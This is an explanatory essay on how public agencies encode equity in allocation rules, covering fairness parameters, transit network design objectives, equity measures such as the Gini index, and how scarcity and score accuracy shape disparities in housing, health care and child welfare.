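Alpha fairness is calculated from benefits, but Karsu and Morton's example gives distances, so an analyst would have to convert them. One natural way is to subtract each distance from 10, which makes the benefits 10, 5 and 5 at the first site and 7, 6 and 6 at the second. When α is 1, alpha fairness compares sums of logarithms, which ranks the sites in the same order as the products of their benefits, so the second site wins by 252 to 250. If the analyst subtracts from 12 instead, the first site wins by 588 to 576, even though α and the distances are the same. So if an agency publishes its α but not how it defines a benefit, including what counts as zero, the public can't tell which site its rule would choose. Chen and Hooker raise a related complaint, that it is unclear how to interpret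 α in practice.

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, propose a rule with a parameter that is easier to explain. It favours the worst-off person until the gap between people reaches a limit, Δ (delta), and then starts to count total benefit. For two people with benefits u₁ and u₂, the score is

2 × the smaller benefit + Δ, if the gap is Δ or less

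u₁ + u₂, if the gap is larger than Δ

A rule may stop favouring the worst-off person when inequality is greatest because a large gap usually means that person is very hard to help. Closing the gap would then take a great deal from everyone else.

Suppose one plan gives two patients 5 more years of healthy life each, and another gives the first patient 4 years and the second patient 12. If Δ is 3, the equal plan scores 13 and the unequal one scores 16, so the rule picks the unequal plan. If Δ is 10, the equal plan wins by 20 to 18. The plans tie when Δ is 6, which is the total number of healthy years the equal plan gives up. So in the two-person case, Δ is the most total benefit the rule will sacrifice for equality, and a health minister could defend or attack that number in public.

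Hooker and Williams considered a simpler option, adding the total benefit to a multiple of the worst-off person's benefit, but objected that any particular multiple is hard to justify. Their own parameter, Δ, has the same units as the benefit. They suggest computing allocations for several values of Δ in typical cases, asking the people affected which allocation they prefer, and then applying the corresponding value every time.

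For n people the score becomes

(n − 1) × Δ + n × the smallest benefit + the sum of whatever each person has beyond the smallest benefit plus Δ

The formula counts everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as if they were at that person's level, and everyone else at their actual level. It also works for groups of different sizes, and standard software solved test problems with a thousand groups in seconds.

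The many-person version can give a lower score to a distribution that most people would call fairer. Suppose three people have benefits of 0, 1 and 10, and Δ is 3. The score is 13. Moving one unit from the richest person to the second poorest leaves them with 0, 2 and 9, but the score falls to 12. The second person is within Δ of the bottom, so the extra unit adds nothing to the score, while the richest person's loss counts in full. Chen and Hooker list this weakness and describe a mirror-image rule without it. That rule maximises total benefit until inequality passes a limit, after which further gains to people already more than Δ above the lowest add nothing to the score.

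With a fixed α, these formulas rank plans the same way even if a smaller budget halves everybody's benefit. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, argue that this is wrong for medical triage, where hospitals normally favour the sickest patients but in a crisis try to save as many lives as they can.

### What transit software actually optimises

Research on automatic transit design mostly uses weighted sums, but these sums seldom weigh ridership against coverage. *One Rule to Bring Them All* (Morozov, Kozliak and colleagues, 2026) tests a typical version, which weighs passengers' average travel time, with a penalty for each change of bus, against the operator's total time to drive every route in both directions. With the weight on passengers, the software built dense, overlapping routes along the busiest corridors. On a standard test network with 15 stops,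 the average trip fell to about 10.4 minutes, but the operator's driving time rose above 350 minutes. With the weight on the operator, the software built sparse, tree-shaped networks.

Minimizing passenger cost or operator cost alone does not produce a coverage network, so changing the weight between them does not move a plan between ridership and coverage. Passenger cost is an average over trips, so a street that generates few trips has little influence on it, and operator cost does not depend on who rides. The closest thing to a coverage goal is a penalty for pairs of places that have demand but no transit path between them. The penalty counts pairs rather than trips, so a pair with one traveller matters as much as a pair with a thousand.

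The word "coverage" is as unreliable in transit planning as in ambulance planning. *Transit Network Design with Two-Level Demand Uncertainties* (2026) describes a model that maximises expected "transit coverage", meaning the number of people who would choose to ride, which is a ridership goal.

A model of Nairobi's privately run minibuses, called matatus, shows the effect of a ridership goal with no minimum service requirement. *Robust Transit Line Planning with Limited Public Data* (2026) compared designs that could each use up to 1,000 vehicles. Running all 272 one-way lines every half hour met 28.6% of the modelled demand. When the optimizer could choose the lines and their frequencies, it kept 166 of them and met 39.7%, serving about 5,000 more passengers an hour. The score counts only total ridership, so it would have risen just as much if some of the 106 closed lines had been the only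 service on their streets.

### The objective J and its two baselines

Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, use an objective function that does include terms for poorly served passengers. Their main subject is how simulated public hearings affect a network, and for comparison they also ran two design programs without any hearings. The formula is

J = 2 × passenger cost + 1 × operator cost + 1 × share of trips without a direct route + 4 × share of trips unserved

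and lower is better. A trip counts as unserved if no route connects its two ends or if it takes more than two changes. Such a trip also lacks a direct route, so it incurs both penalties. Outside the formula there is a floor: every stop must be on at least one route.

The equity-weighted program uses all four terms. The standard program sets the last two weights to zero, leaving only passenger and operator cost. Cho and Wu ran both on two test networks, with 15 and 30 stops.

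| Network and program | Passenger cost | Operator cost | Direct trips | Unserved trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 stops, equity-weighted | 16.3 | 116 | 84% | 0% |
| 15 stops, standard | 21.6 | 66 | 56% | 17% |
| 30 stops, equity-weighted | 34.5 | 139 | 16% | 50% |
| 30 stops, standard | 38.8 | 85 | 8% | 77% |

The equity terms probably do not eliminate unserved trips on the small network in exchange for a 76% rise in operator cost, though they appear to at first.

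The standard program searches by building routes greedily and then improving them with small changes. The equity-weighted program keeps several partial plans going at once and simulates the full travel demand at each step. Cho and Wu credit its strong results to this better information rather than to having the right weights.

The sizes of the terms also matter. Unserved trips have the largest weight in the formula, 4, but it multiplies a share that can never exceed 1, while operator cost has a weight of 1 and reaches 116. If the network failed every traveller, J would rise by 5, the same as adding 5 units of operator cost. With the small network's results, J as printed is about 149 for the equity-weighted plan and 110 for the standard plan. The standard plan therefore scores better even with the equity terms included, although it leaves a sixth of trips unserved. Unless the code rescales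 the terms before adding them, the equity weights can hardly have guided the search, and we can learn little about the price of equity from the comparison.

Rescaling is the usual fix, and Cho and Wu apply it in another part of the experiment. They convert each term to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in a catalogue of published plans. This makes the weights look comparable, but the exchange rate between the terms then depends on which plans are in the catalogue. In the town with networks A, B and C, equal weights on rescaled boardings and coverage give A and C a score of 1 each. If someone adds network D, a plan nobody wants, with 2,000 boardings and 95% coverage, the range of boardings widens much more than the range of coverage. Each boarding then counts for less, and the town's choice changes from a tie to C, by 1.39 to 1. An agency that publishes its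 weights should give them in real units, such as boardings per point of coverage.

### Equity terms in Chicago, Xi'an and Amsterdam

Ng, Raymer and colleagues (2025), in *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services*, compared two objectives more cleanly, using the same model for both. They redesigned the Greater Chicago transit network, which serves an area of 8.3 million people, with and without shared self-driving vehicles. The standard objective minimises the combined cost to travellers and operators. The other divides the value of travellers' time by the ratio of their zone's income to the regional average, so an hour of travel counts double in a zone with half the average income.

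Under the standard objective, the lowest income group could reach 2% fewer jobs by transit within 45 minutes than the group earning over $150,000. Under the income-weighted objective, it could reach 5% more. The average zone could reach about 12% of the region's jobs in either case, but this doesn't show the full tradeoff because neither objective measures job access. The standard objective minimizes total cost, so the income-weighted plan cannot have a lower total cost and presumably has a somewhat higher one.

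In the versions with self-driving vehicles, the income-weighted objective reversed the gap between income groups but made access vary slightly more from zone to zone. The highest earners lost some access within 45 minutes, and the northern and northwestern suburbs gained less. The model counts only trips that people already make by transit or taxi. A poor district with no buses generates few such trips, so doubling the value of the hours they involve adds little to the district's weight in the optimization.

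Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, changed the formula more drastically. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, to plan an additional metro line in Xi'an, China, and in Amsterdam. They divided each city into five groups by local house prices and tried four rewards. One was the total travel demand the line would serve. Two were weighted sums of the five groups' demand. Each group's weight was half the previous group's in one and a quarter of it in the other, so the first group got about 52% of the total weight in the milder version and 75% in the steeper one. The last reward counted only demand from the fifth of areas with the lowest house prices.

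Maximising total demand gave the richest groups more than the poorest in both cities, and the gap was wider in Amsterdam, where expensive areas dominate the centre. The weighted sums evened out the benefits, but steeper weights reduced total demand more. The two cities differed most under the poorest-first reward. In Xi'an, where rich and poor areas are more mixed, the line built for the poorest group also served the others, while in Amsterdam, where the poorest areas are concentrated in the southeast, it served almost nobody else. The same rule can therefore serve other groups well in one city and poorly in another, so a council that borrows a formula from elsewhere should work out its effects in its own city.

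In the study, the program scored 57.9 on total demand in Xi'an and 14.65 on the poorest group's demand. These are different quantities, so the gap between them does not show how much total demand was given up for fairness. To find that, an analyst would have to compare the total demand served by both lines. The written definition of the weighted sums also seems to contain a mistake. It sorts the groups from best-served to worst-served and gives the first the largest weight, which would favour the people who already have the most. The results show the opposite, so the code presumably sorts them the other way, but anyone who implemented the published formula as written would build the wrong line.

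The search method can matter more than the formula. In Xi'an, a simple greedy search scored 33.8 on total demand, against 62.7 for the best method. In Amsterdam, that same method led on total demand and on the poorest group's demand, but a genetic algorithm, which breeds new plans from good ones, beat it on both weighted sums, by 1.35 to 0.76 with the steeper weights. If an agency finds that fairer plans lose a lot of total demand, the reason may just be that its search method is bad at finding fair plans. *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes* (2025) compared route-design methods on Bloomington's street network and also found that none of its simple methods did best on every measure.

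### Matching the form to the decision

Budget splits suit elected boards that set spending in public. Anyone with the accounts can check a split, and it requires no model of ridership. Pennsylvania split its $1.07 billion share of a national settlement with opioid companies, paid over 18 years, giving 70% to its 67 counties, 15% to local bodies that had sued, and 15% to the state. The drawback is that the implied weight changes with the budget, so a board that relies on a split should ask staff to recalculate the weight after any large budget change.

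A floor is better for a minimum that people are entitled to, such as an ambulance within a certain time or a van for someone who cannot use the bus. Under a floor, extra riders cannot make up for the loss of that minimum, which is how most people think of it. The agency has to say in advance what it will do if it can't afford the floor, and it should use the optimizer to calculate what it would give up by raising the floor one point.

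Weighted sums work best for small decisions that come up many times a day and whose effects are all measured in the same units. If a bus carrying 30 people waits one minute so that four others avoid a 20-minute wait, the passengers lose 30 passenger-minutes and the four save 80. A dispatcher can apply an exchange rate to those numbers, and a supervisor can explain it. For a once-in-a-decade redesign, a single weight obscures too much of the tradeoff, and the optimizer may miss some of the best compromises entirely.

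Inequality-averse functions are for dividing one kind of benefit among many recipients, such as clinic hours among districts. They fit the choice between ridership and coverage badly, because boardings and coverage are not two people's shares of the same thing. The Hooker–Williams rule makes most sense where some recipients are extremely expensive to help, as in health care. Alpha fairness makes most sense where the agency wants priority to rise smoothly with need and can accept a parameter that is hard to explain. When Chen, Newton and Griffin studied how Pennsylvania might divide the counties' money, they also tried a plain weighted sum of each county's measured harms, because officials find it simple and transparent. They calculated how much fairness this simpler method gave up, and called the loss the "price of interpretability".

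Their work also combines forms. They measured each county's "regret", which is how far its allocation falls short, in relative terms, of the most it could claim under the harm measure that favours it most. A state can set a limit on regret, which works like a floor, and then find the plan within that limit that stays closest to all the measures of need.

A transit agency could also combine forms, with a floor for paratransit, a split between ridership and coverage buses, and a weighted sum for the routes within each share. It would then have to state whether it funds paratransit before the split or from one of the shares. Suppose paratransit takes 10% of the budget and the split is 80% for ridership and 20% for coverage. If the agency funds paratransit before the split, a rise in its cost to 15% of the budget shrinks ridership buses from 72% to 68% and coverage buses from 18% to 17%. If paratransit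 is part of the coverage share, ridership keeps its 80% and coverage buses fall from 10% to 5%, losing half of their service.

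## Which measure of equity should a system report, and how does scarcity change it?

A published formula shows residents what an agency was aiming for, but not how much service each of them ends up with. Agencies report the results with equity measures, numbers that summarise how evenly or fairly a plan divides a service. The common measures often differ on which of two plans is fairer. A budget cut also affects them differently, and some improve when everybody gets less.

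### Five ways to compare two plans

A made-up town has five neighbourhoods of equal population, and its planners count the jobs that a resident of each can reach by bus within 45 minutes. Under Plan A, a resident of one neighbourhood can reach 10,000 jobs, and a resident of each of the other four can reach 40,000. Under Plan B, the five neighbourhoods' figures are 20,000, 20,000, 30,000, 50,000 and 90,000.

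| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average jobs reachable | 34,000 | 42,000 | B |
| Gini index | 0.14 | 0.32 | A |
| Jobs reachable from the worst-off neighbourhood | 10,000 | 20,000 | B |
| Share of residents below a minimum of 25,000 jobs | 20% | 40% | A |
| Average shortfall below that minimum | 12% | 8% | B |

The Gini index comes from the study of wealth. An analyst adds up the differences between every pair of neighbourhoods and scales the result:

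Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs ÷ (number of neighbourhoods² × average)

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same access and close to 1 when one place has nearly all of it. In Plan A, four pairs of neighbourhoods differ by 30,000 jobs and the other six don't differ, so the index is 120,000 ÷ (25 × 34,000), or 0.14. Plan A scores better than Plan B because four of its neighbourhoods are identical, although the fifth has no more than half the access of any neighbourhood in Plan B.

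Judging a plan by how the worst-off person fares under it reverses the ranking. This rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose an arrangement without knowing what their own position in it would be. Karsu and Morton describe it as one of the simplest and most common ways to bring equity into a planning model.

The share of people below a minimum depends heavily on where the agency draws the line. Plan A leaves fewer people short at 25,000 jobs, but at 15,000 it still leaves 20% short, while Plan B leaves nobody short. The average shortfall also reflects how far below the line people are. It is the average, over the whole town, of each person's shortfall as a fraction of the minimum, with zero for everyone above the line. Plan B has a smaller average shortfall at 25,000 because its two poorly served neighbourhoods miss that line by only a fifth.

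These measures reflect different ideas of fairness. Ojha (2026), in *Uncovering how transport access reduces deprivation when colocation misleads*, contrasts the aim of lifting everyone above a minimum with the aim of making access equal. A city that aims for a minimum has little reason to care about the Gini index. If Plan B's best-served neighbourhood lost 40,000 of its 90,000 jobs, the index would improve from 0.32 to 0.21 even though nobody would be better off.

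The Gini index also doesn't depend on who lives in each neighbourhood. Suppose the two poorest neighbourhoods in Plan B are the ones whose residents can reach 50,000 and 90,000 jobs. Their average is then 70,000, against 23,000 for the rest of town. If the two poorest are instead the ones with 20,000 each, their average is 20,000, against 57,000 for the rest of town. The index is 0.32 in both cases.

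Measures of the gap between groups can show whether access favors the rich or the poor, which the Gini index can't. CRAN's *Calculating accessibility inequality and poverty*, a guide to a free software package, describes two of them. The Palma ratio divides the average access of the richest 10% of residents by that of the poorest 40%. The concentration index ranks people by income and runs from −1, when the poorest place has all the access, to 1, when the richest has it all. On the guide's sample data, the Gini index is 0.47 and the Palma ratio is 3.8, so the richest 10% have on average 3.8 times as much access as the poorest 40%.

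Transit access relative to car access is another possible measure. In their Chicago study, Ng and colleagues divided the number of jobs reachable by transit by the number reachable by car. The ratio is informative because transit riders and drivers compete for the same jobs, but it also rises when traffic gets worse.

In *Advances and pitfalls in measuring transportation equity*, Karner, Pereira and Farber (2023) criticise two of the most popular methods, the Gini index and maps of "transit deserts" (places where need for transit exceeds supply). Using Washington, D.C.'s 2020 service cuts as a test case, they argue that both methods fit poorly with the moral principles researchers use to justify them. In the made-up town, for example, a planner who wants nobody stranded could use the Gini index and choose Plan A.

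### Houston before and after

Houston's 2015 redesign shows the same disagreement in a real city. In *Practical Measures for Advancing Public Transit Equity and Access*, Karner, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared that year's May and August timetables, so their figures include the two new light rail lines and the new bus network. They counted people living within a quarter mile of a bus stop or half a mile of a rail station as near service. The job figures below are for residents within a mile of a stop.

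| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People near any service | 1,767,000 | 1,772,000 |
| Share of those people near frequent service | 37% | 51% |
| Jobs reachable in 60 minutes, Tuesday 6–8 am | 306,000 | 299,000 |
| Jobs reachable in 60 minutes, Sunday 12–2 pm | 193,000 | 261,000 |

METRO could have used this table to describe the redesign as neutral, a large gain or a small loss. The totals also don't show differences between groups. On Tuesday mornings, access to jobs barely changed for White and Asian residents but fell 3.4% for Black residents and 4.7% for Latino residents. Karner and colleagues found nothing that needed attention on the measure transit agencies use most, the number of people near any stop.

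On Sundays every group's access to jobs rose by at least 31%, but it rose 40% for White residents and 32% for Black residents. The gap between them widened from about 108,000 jobs to 164,000. As with Albuquerque's two concepts, the judgment of equity depends on whether a planner cares more about the access of the group with less or about the gap, so an agency should report both.

Even the direction of a gap can depend on whom the analyst counts. Before the redesign, among people living within a mile of a stop, Black residents could reach 37% fewer jobs by transit on a Tuesday morning than White residents. Across all of Harris County, Black residents could reach 2% more. Both figures are correct. They differ because about 72% of the county's Black residents lived within a mile of a stop, compared with 45% of White residents, and anyone farther away counted as having no transit access.

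Small technical choices also affect the results. One of the free programs that Karner and colleagues used sets the wait for the first bus to zero unless the analyst changes the setting. That makes sense for someone planning a trip by timetable, but it makes an hourly bus look nearly as good as a frequent one, so it would overstate the access a coverage network provides. A hard limit of 60 minutes counts a job 59 minutes away in full but excludes one 61 minutes away.

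### Fair compared with what?

All these comparisons treat equal access as the ideal. Rubensson, Susilo and Cats (2020), in *Fair accessibility*, think that is unrealistic because dense and central places are much cheaper to serve. They used a statistical model to predict the access each part of Stockholm County should have, given its density and distance from the centre, and counted only the difference between actual and predicted access as inequity. Access in the county seemed to favour people with higher incomes before this adjustment, but favoured people with lower incomes after it.

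They also tested a plan for commuter trains to skip some of the more central stations so that people from remote areas would have faster journeys. By their measure, the plan made access more unequal overall but more favourable to low earners.

Adjusting for density is useful, but it builds in a policy choice. An analyst who treats density as a legitimate reason for better service has already accepted much of the argument for running buses where the most people will ride them. A resident of a sparse district could reply that the lack of buses there is the inequity the agency should count.

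An agency can reduce these problems by reporting each group's access in real units, along with the number of people below whatever minimum it has promised. Readers can use those figures to calculate a gap, a ratio or an approximate Gini index, but they can't recover a particular group's access from a Gini index. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also recommend choosing the indicators most strongly tied to the outcome the agency wants. If the goal is economic security for poor households, the number of jobs they can reach is more closely tied to it than spending on their bus routes.

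### Priority orders and weighted shares

Some services, such as apartments, can't be provided in part, so equity depends on each person's chance of getting a place. Two rules for assigning places are common. Under a priority order, an agency serves one group fully before the next gets anything. Under weighted shares, it gives each group a fixed percentage of the places.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, worked out what each rule does as places become scarce. For weighted shares, the chance of a person in a given group is

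chance = (places × group's weight ÷ sum of all weights) ÷ people in the group

with a maximum of 1. Under a priority order, the chance is 1 for every group that fits within the budget and 0 for every group after the places run out. In the group where they run out, everyone has an equal chance at what is left.

Suppose 100 people need housing, in groups of 20, 30 and 50. The city either ranks the groups in that order or gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20. The table shows each person's chance of getting a place when the city has 40 places and after a cut to 20.

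| Group | Weighted shares, 40 places | Weighted shares, 20 places | Priority order, 40 places | Priority order, 20 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (20 people) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second (30 people) | 40% | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| Third (50 people) | 16% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

With weighted shares, a person in the first group is 6.25 times as likely to get a place as a person in the third at either budget, because the budget cancels out of the ratio. The absolute gap between the two groups falls from 84 percentage points to 42 at the smaller budget. The city could truthfully announce that it had halved the gap, even though it did so only by halving everyone's chances.

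Under the priority order, the third group gets nothing at either budget, and the second group bears the whole cut, losing all 20 of its places. Under weighted shares, the first, second and third groups lose 10, 6 and 4 places. Some people will think the priority order is right, because the first group's need is greatest and a cut is no reason to abandon them. But a city that describes its policy only as "neediest first" has not told the second group that it could lose all its places if the budget is cut.

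Weighted shares can leave places empty even when places are plentiful. With 100 places for the 100 people, the city would set aside 50 for the first group, which has only 20 members. Unless the city reassigns the 30 spare places, they stay empty while 30 people in the third group go without. Moon and Guha assume that nobody reassigns spare places because this keeps the comparison simple, but they note that many real systems do. A city that uses weighted shares should publish its rule for spare places along with the weights.

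They focus mainly on people who differ in ways that aren't part of the ranking. Using October 2024 counts of people in the shelters of a large North American city, they imagined giving permanent housing to 5% of them, with families ahead of single adults. Refugees would have a 5.5% chance and others 4.4%, presumably because more of the refugees are in families. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance is 26% higher. With weights of 70 for families and 30 for single adults, that relative advantage falls to 13%.

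The fall to 13% depends heavily on the weights, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily. If each group's weight had matched its share of the shelter population, refugees and others would have had equal chances. A weight of 100 for families would have produced the same result as the priority order.

Moon and Guha argue that policymakers tend to look at the absolute gap, while people on the waiting list experience the ratio. I think they are right that a small absolute gap can be falsely reassuring when hardly anyone gets a place. But ratios change sharply when chances are low. In one of their examples, two groups have chances of 40% and 1%, and a budget increase adds one point to each. The gap stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. Housing one more person in every hundred halves the reported inequality, which is as misleading in its way as the city's announcement about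 the gap.

The ratio also has a ceiling under a priority order with fixed groups. Once all the places go to families, cutting more places lowers refugees' and others' chances in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. It can become extreme only if some kind of person is almost absent from the top group.

### Does a more accurate score make allocation less equal?

Systems that score each person separately have no such ceiling. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, August 2026) argues that in these systems scarcity and accuracy multiply each other's effect on inequality.

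In their model, each person has a true level of need, which follows a bell curve within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The averages of the two groups differ by Δ. The system can't observe need directly, so it ranks people by

score = ρ × need + √(1 − ρ²) × random noise

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between score and need. When ρ is 0 the ranking is a lottery, and when it is 1 the ranking is perfect. Everyone who scores above a cutoff, t, gets the service, and scarcer places mean a higher cutoff. When t is high, the ratio between the two groups' chances grows in proportion to

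exp(t × ρ × Δ)

The exponential comes from the shape of the bell curve, whose height at a distance x from the centre is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Dividing one group's curve by the other's at the cutoff t cancels the t² terms in the exponent and leaves t × ρ × Δ, plus a part that doesn't depend on t. A bell curve thins out faster farther from its centre, so raising the cutoff removes a larger fraction of the group whose centre is farther from the cutoff.

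Suppose two groups have average needs of 0.5 and 0, and the cutoff is 2. If ρ is 0.5, the system serves 4.0% of the needier group and 2.3% of the other, a ratio of about 1.8. If ρ is 1, it serves 6.7% and 2.3%, a ratio of 2.9.

In that comparison, the better system serves more people. If the groups are the same size and the number of places is fixed, the cutoff must rise to about 2.17. The less needy group's chance then falls from 2.3% to 1.5%, and the ratio reaches about 3.2. Moon and colleagues conclude that noise in the old, imprecise systems accidentally protected some groups, and that better scoring removes that protection.

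In the same model, noise keeps the two groups' chances closer together by giving places to people who need them less. With the cutoff at 2, the people served from the less needy group have an average need of about 1.2 when ρ is 0.5 and 2.4 when ρ is 1.

### Child welfare and cancer data

Moon and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of records. The first was 37,201 case notes on 583 families from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified whether each note showed progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not. The average score was 0.443 for the 178 families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for the 405 served by outer teams. If the agency could help only the 5% of families with the highest scores, it would pick 9.1% of inner-city families and 3.2% of the others, a ratio of nearly 3.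 If it could help a quarter of families, the ratio would be about 1.5.

The ratio of 3 is based on about 29 families, roughly 16 from the inner city and 13 from elsewhere, so a few different scores would change it a lot. The score is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. A note about a routine phone call may show no progress without showing any danger, so a family whose caseworker writes down every call could get a higher score.

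The cancer data are much stronger. Moon and colleagues used US registry data on 135,482 breast cancer patients diagnosed between 2012 and 2021, 118,662 of them non-Hispanic White and 16,820 non-Hispanic Black. They trained a model to predict death from the disease within five years, using age and tumour details but not race. The table shows the percentage of each group that would get a place if places went first to patients with the highest predicted risk.

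| Places for | Black patients | White patients | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of patients | 83.1% | 73.9% | 9 points | 1.1 |
| 45% of patients | 58.7% | 43.1% | 16 points | 1.4 |
| 25% of patients | 37.3% | 23.3% | 14 points | 1.6 |
| 5% of patients | 8.8% | 4.5% | 4 points | 2.0 |

As places fall from 45% to 5%, the gap shrinks by nearly three-quarters while the ratio keeps rising. With the same patients and scores, a hospital would seem to be getting fairer if it reported the gap and less fair if it reported the ratio.

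Moon and colleagues also degraded the scores by adding random noise, and the disparities shrank in both datasets. This was almost mathematically certain, because enough noise makes any ranking effectively random. The amount of noise may also be unrealistic. The scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Unless the researchers rescaled them first, their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 even when ρ is 0.9, which would swamp the signal. So the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of how much inequality a real improvement in accuracy would add.

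### When a larger disparity is the right answer

In the cancer data, the system favours Black patients, who have the greater need. Within five years, 10.7% of the Black patients died of the disease, against 5.5% of the White patients. That ratio of about 2 almost exactly matches how much more likely Black patients are to get a place when 5% of patients can have one. If the places are for faster treatment, a system that chose Black and White patients at equal rates would ignore a real difference in risk.

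Moon and colleagues partly concede this. They call their result "agnostic to the normative value" of the resource, and say that whether the disparity helps or harms people depends on what the system hands out and who scores highly. Extra attention from a child welfare agency, for example, may be welcome support or intrusive surveillance.

I don't think a rising ratio is evidence of unfairness by itself. We also need to know whether the score measures need equally well in both groups. If Black patients had scored higher but died no more often, the ratio of 2 would be a serious problem, and a more consistent ranking would make it worse. The match in death rates is encouraging but not conclusive, because the patients most likely to die are not always those whom faster treatment would help most. Moon and colleagues add that marginalised people usually have less complete records, so a score may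 be less accurate for them, and they expect this to widen the disparity.

They suggest two remedies besides adding places. An agency could group scores into bands and treat everyone in a band alike, or hold a lottery weighted by score. Both make sense where the score can't reliably separate a person at 0.81 from one at 0.79. Where it can, a lottery takes places from people who need them more, and the agency should say it accepts this tradeoff.

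### Stating the tradeoff at several budgets

A council that rations places, like the board of the ten-bus town, needs a table showing what each rule does at several budgets. Moon and colleagues recommend that agencies report the ratio between groups across a range of plausible budgets and levels of accuracy, as a stress test. I would also report each group's actual chance, because in the housing example everyone's chances halved and the ratio alone didn't show it.

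Transit planners already make similar comparisons. TransitCenter's *How government funding scenarios impact access to jobs by public transit* (2024) compared several scenarios for Washington's transit agency. Without newly approved government money, service cuts would have left the average person with access to 100,000 fewer jobs. A redesign of the bus network, which the agency couldn't carry out until it secured more funding, would add access to 15,000. Avoiding the cuts therefore mattered far more to the average resident than the redesign. Separate figures for low-income residents, or for people left below a minimum, would show who stood to lose most.

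The housing example shows how a council could use such a table. Suppose it promises everyone in need at least a one-in-ten chance of a place. With weights of 50, 30 and 20, it can keep that promise with as few as 25 places. Under the priority order it needs 55, because the first two groups take the first 50 and the third group needs five more. A council with 40 places could therefore keep the promise with the weights but not with the priority order.

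## How do weights get into a system without anyone choosing them?

The council in the housing example chose its own weights, so it could work out their effects at different budgets, but many public bodies run systems whose weights nobody chose. An office buys a program that predicts one quantity, feeds it whatever records are available, or settles a small detail of the procedure, and that decision makes the system favour some people over others. These implied weights can come from what a system predicts, gaps in its records, the order of its steps, or its time horizon.

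### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program with records from a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The program scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

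At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. So around that cutoff, each of a Black patient's illnesses counted about four-fifths as much as a White patient's. Nobody had set that weight, and the developer had left race out of the data.

The weight came from using medical spending as a proxy for need. Need for care is hard to measure, so the developer trained the program to predict each patient's spending in the next year. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar spending. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distrust, discrimination, and practical barriers that keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor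 even when they have insurance. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates how sick people are when hospitals and insurers spend less on them.

To see how much the proxy mattered, the researchers trained their own models, changing only the outcome to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the outcome was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The group selected by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the group selected by predicted flare-ups, so a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients has a reason to predict cost. Predicting cost therefore reflects a judgment about what the scheme is for, which the hospital took on when it acquired the software.

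The study's best-known estimate is that closing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation behind this estimate swaps patients according to their actual health during the year, which no program can know in advance. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by predicting illness.

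Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but did little to correct the low share of Black patients. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each level of the score. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on a fix, and that Obermeyer wanted companies to run basic checks before their products reach patients. One developer's fix would not change the underlying practice of judging these programs by how well they predict cost. The Society of Actuaries measured accuracy that way when it evaluated the ten most widely used programs of this kind.

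Publishing the formula would have given readers a long list of claims data with no mention of race. Telling them in one sentence that the score predicts next year's spending would have been more useful. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so readers would have known to check the scores for that gap. Measuring the weight takes one more table, showing how ill the patients in each group are at the same score, and the hospital already had the records to make it.

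### Records that exist only where service does

Even perfect boarding counts don't measure demand on a street without a bus. An optimizer that treats boardings as demand will set that street's demand to zero and send no service there, so next year's count will be zero too. Ng and colleagues' Chicago model, which counted only existing trips, had a milder version of this problem. Any weight a board publishes for coverage or for poor districts has no effect when it is multiplied by zero demand. An agency can get around this by estimating demand from homes, jobs and car ownership, which exist even where there is no bus service.

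Complaint lines also introduce weights, though less obviously. New Yorkers report fallen trees and similar problems through the city's 311 service, and the parks department sends inspectors in response. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, studied the response times the city publicly promises, such as eight days for illegal tree damage. Those times are counted from when somebody makes a report, so they leave out the delay between an incident and its first report. Earlier research that they summarise found that this delay varies across the city and with residents' social and economic circumstances.

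Nobody records when a tree fell, so that finding relies on duplicate reports to estimate the delay before the first report. In a made-up example, 100 fallen trees in each of two districts wait eight days for an inspector after the first report, which makes 800 tree-days per district. During that time, residents of District A make 400 duplicate reports, or one every two days for each tree. Residents of District B make 80, or one every ten days. If people report at the same steady rate before the first report as after it, the first report takes about two days in A and ten in B. The city keeps its eight-day promise in both districts, but a fallen tree waits about 10 days in A and 18 in B.

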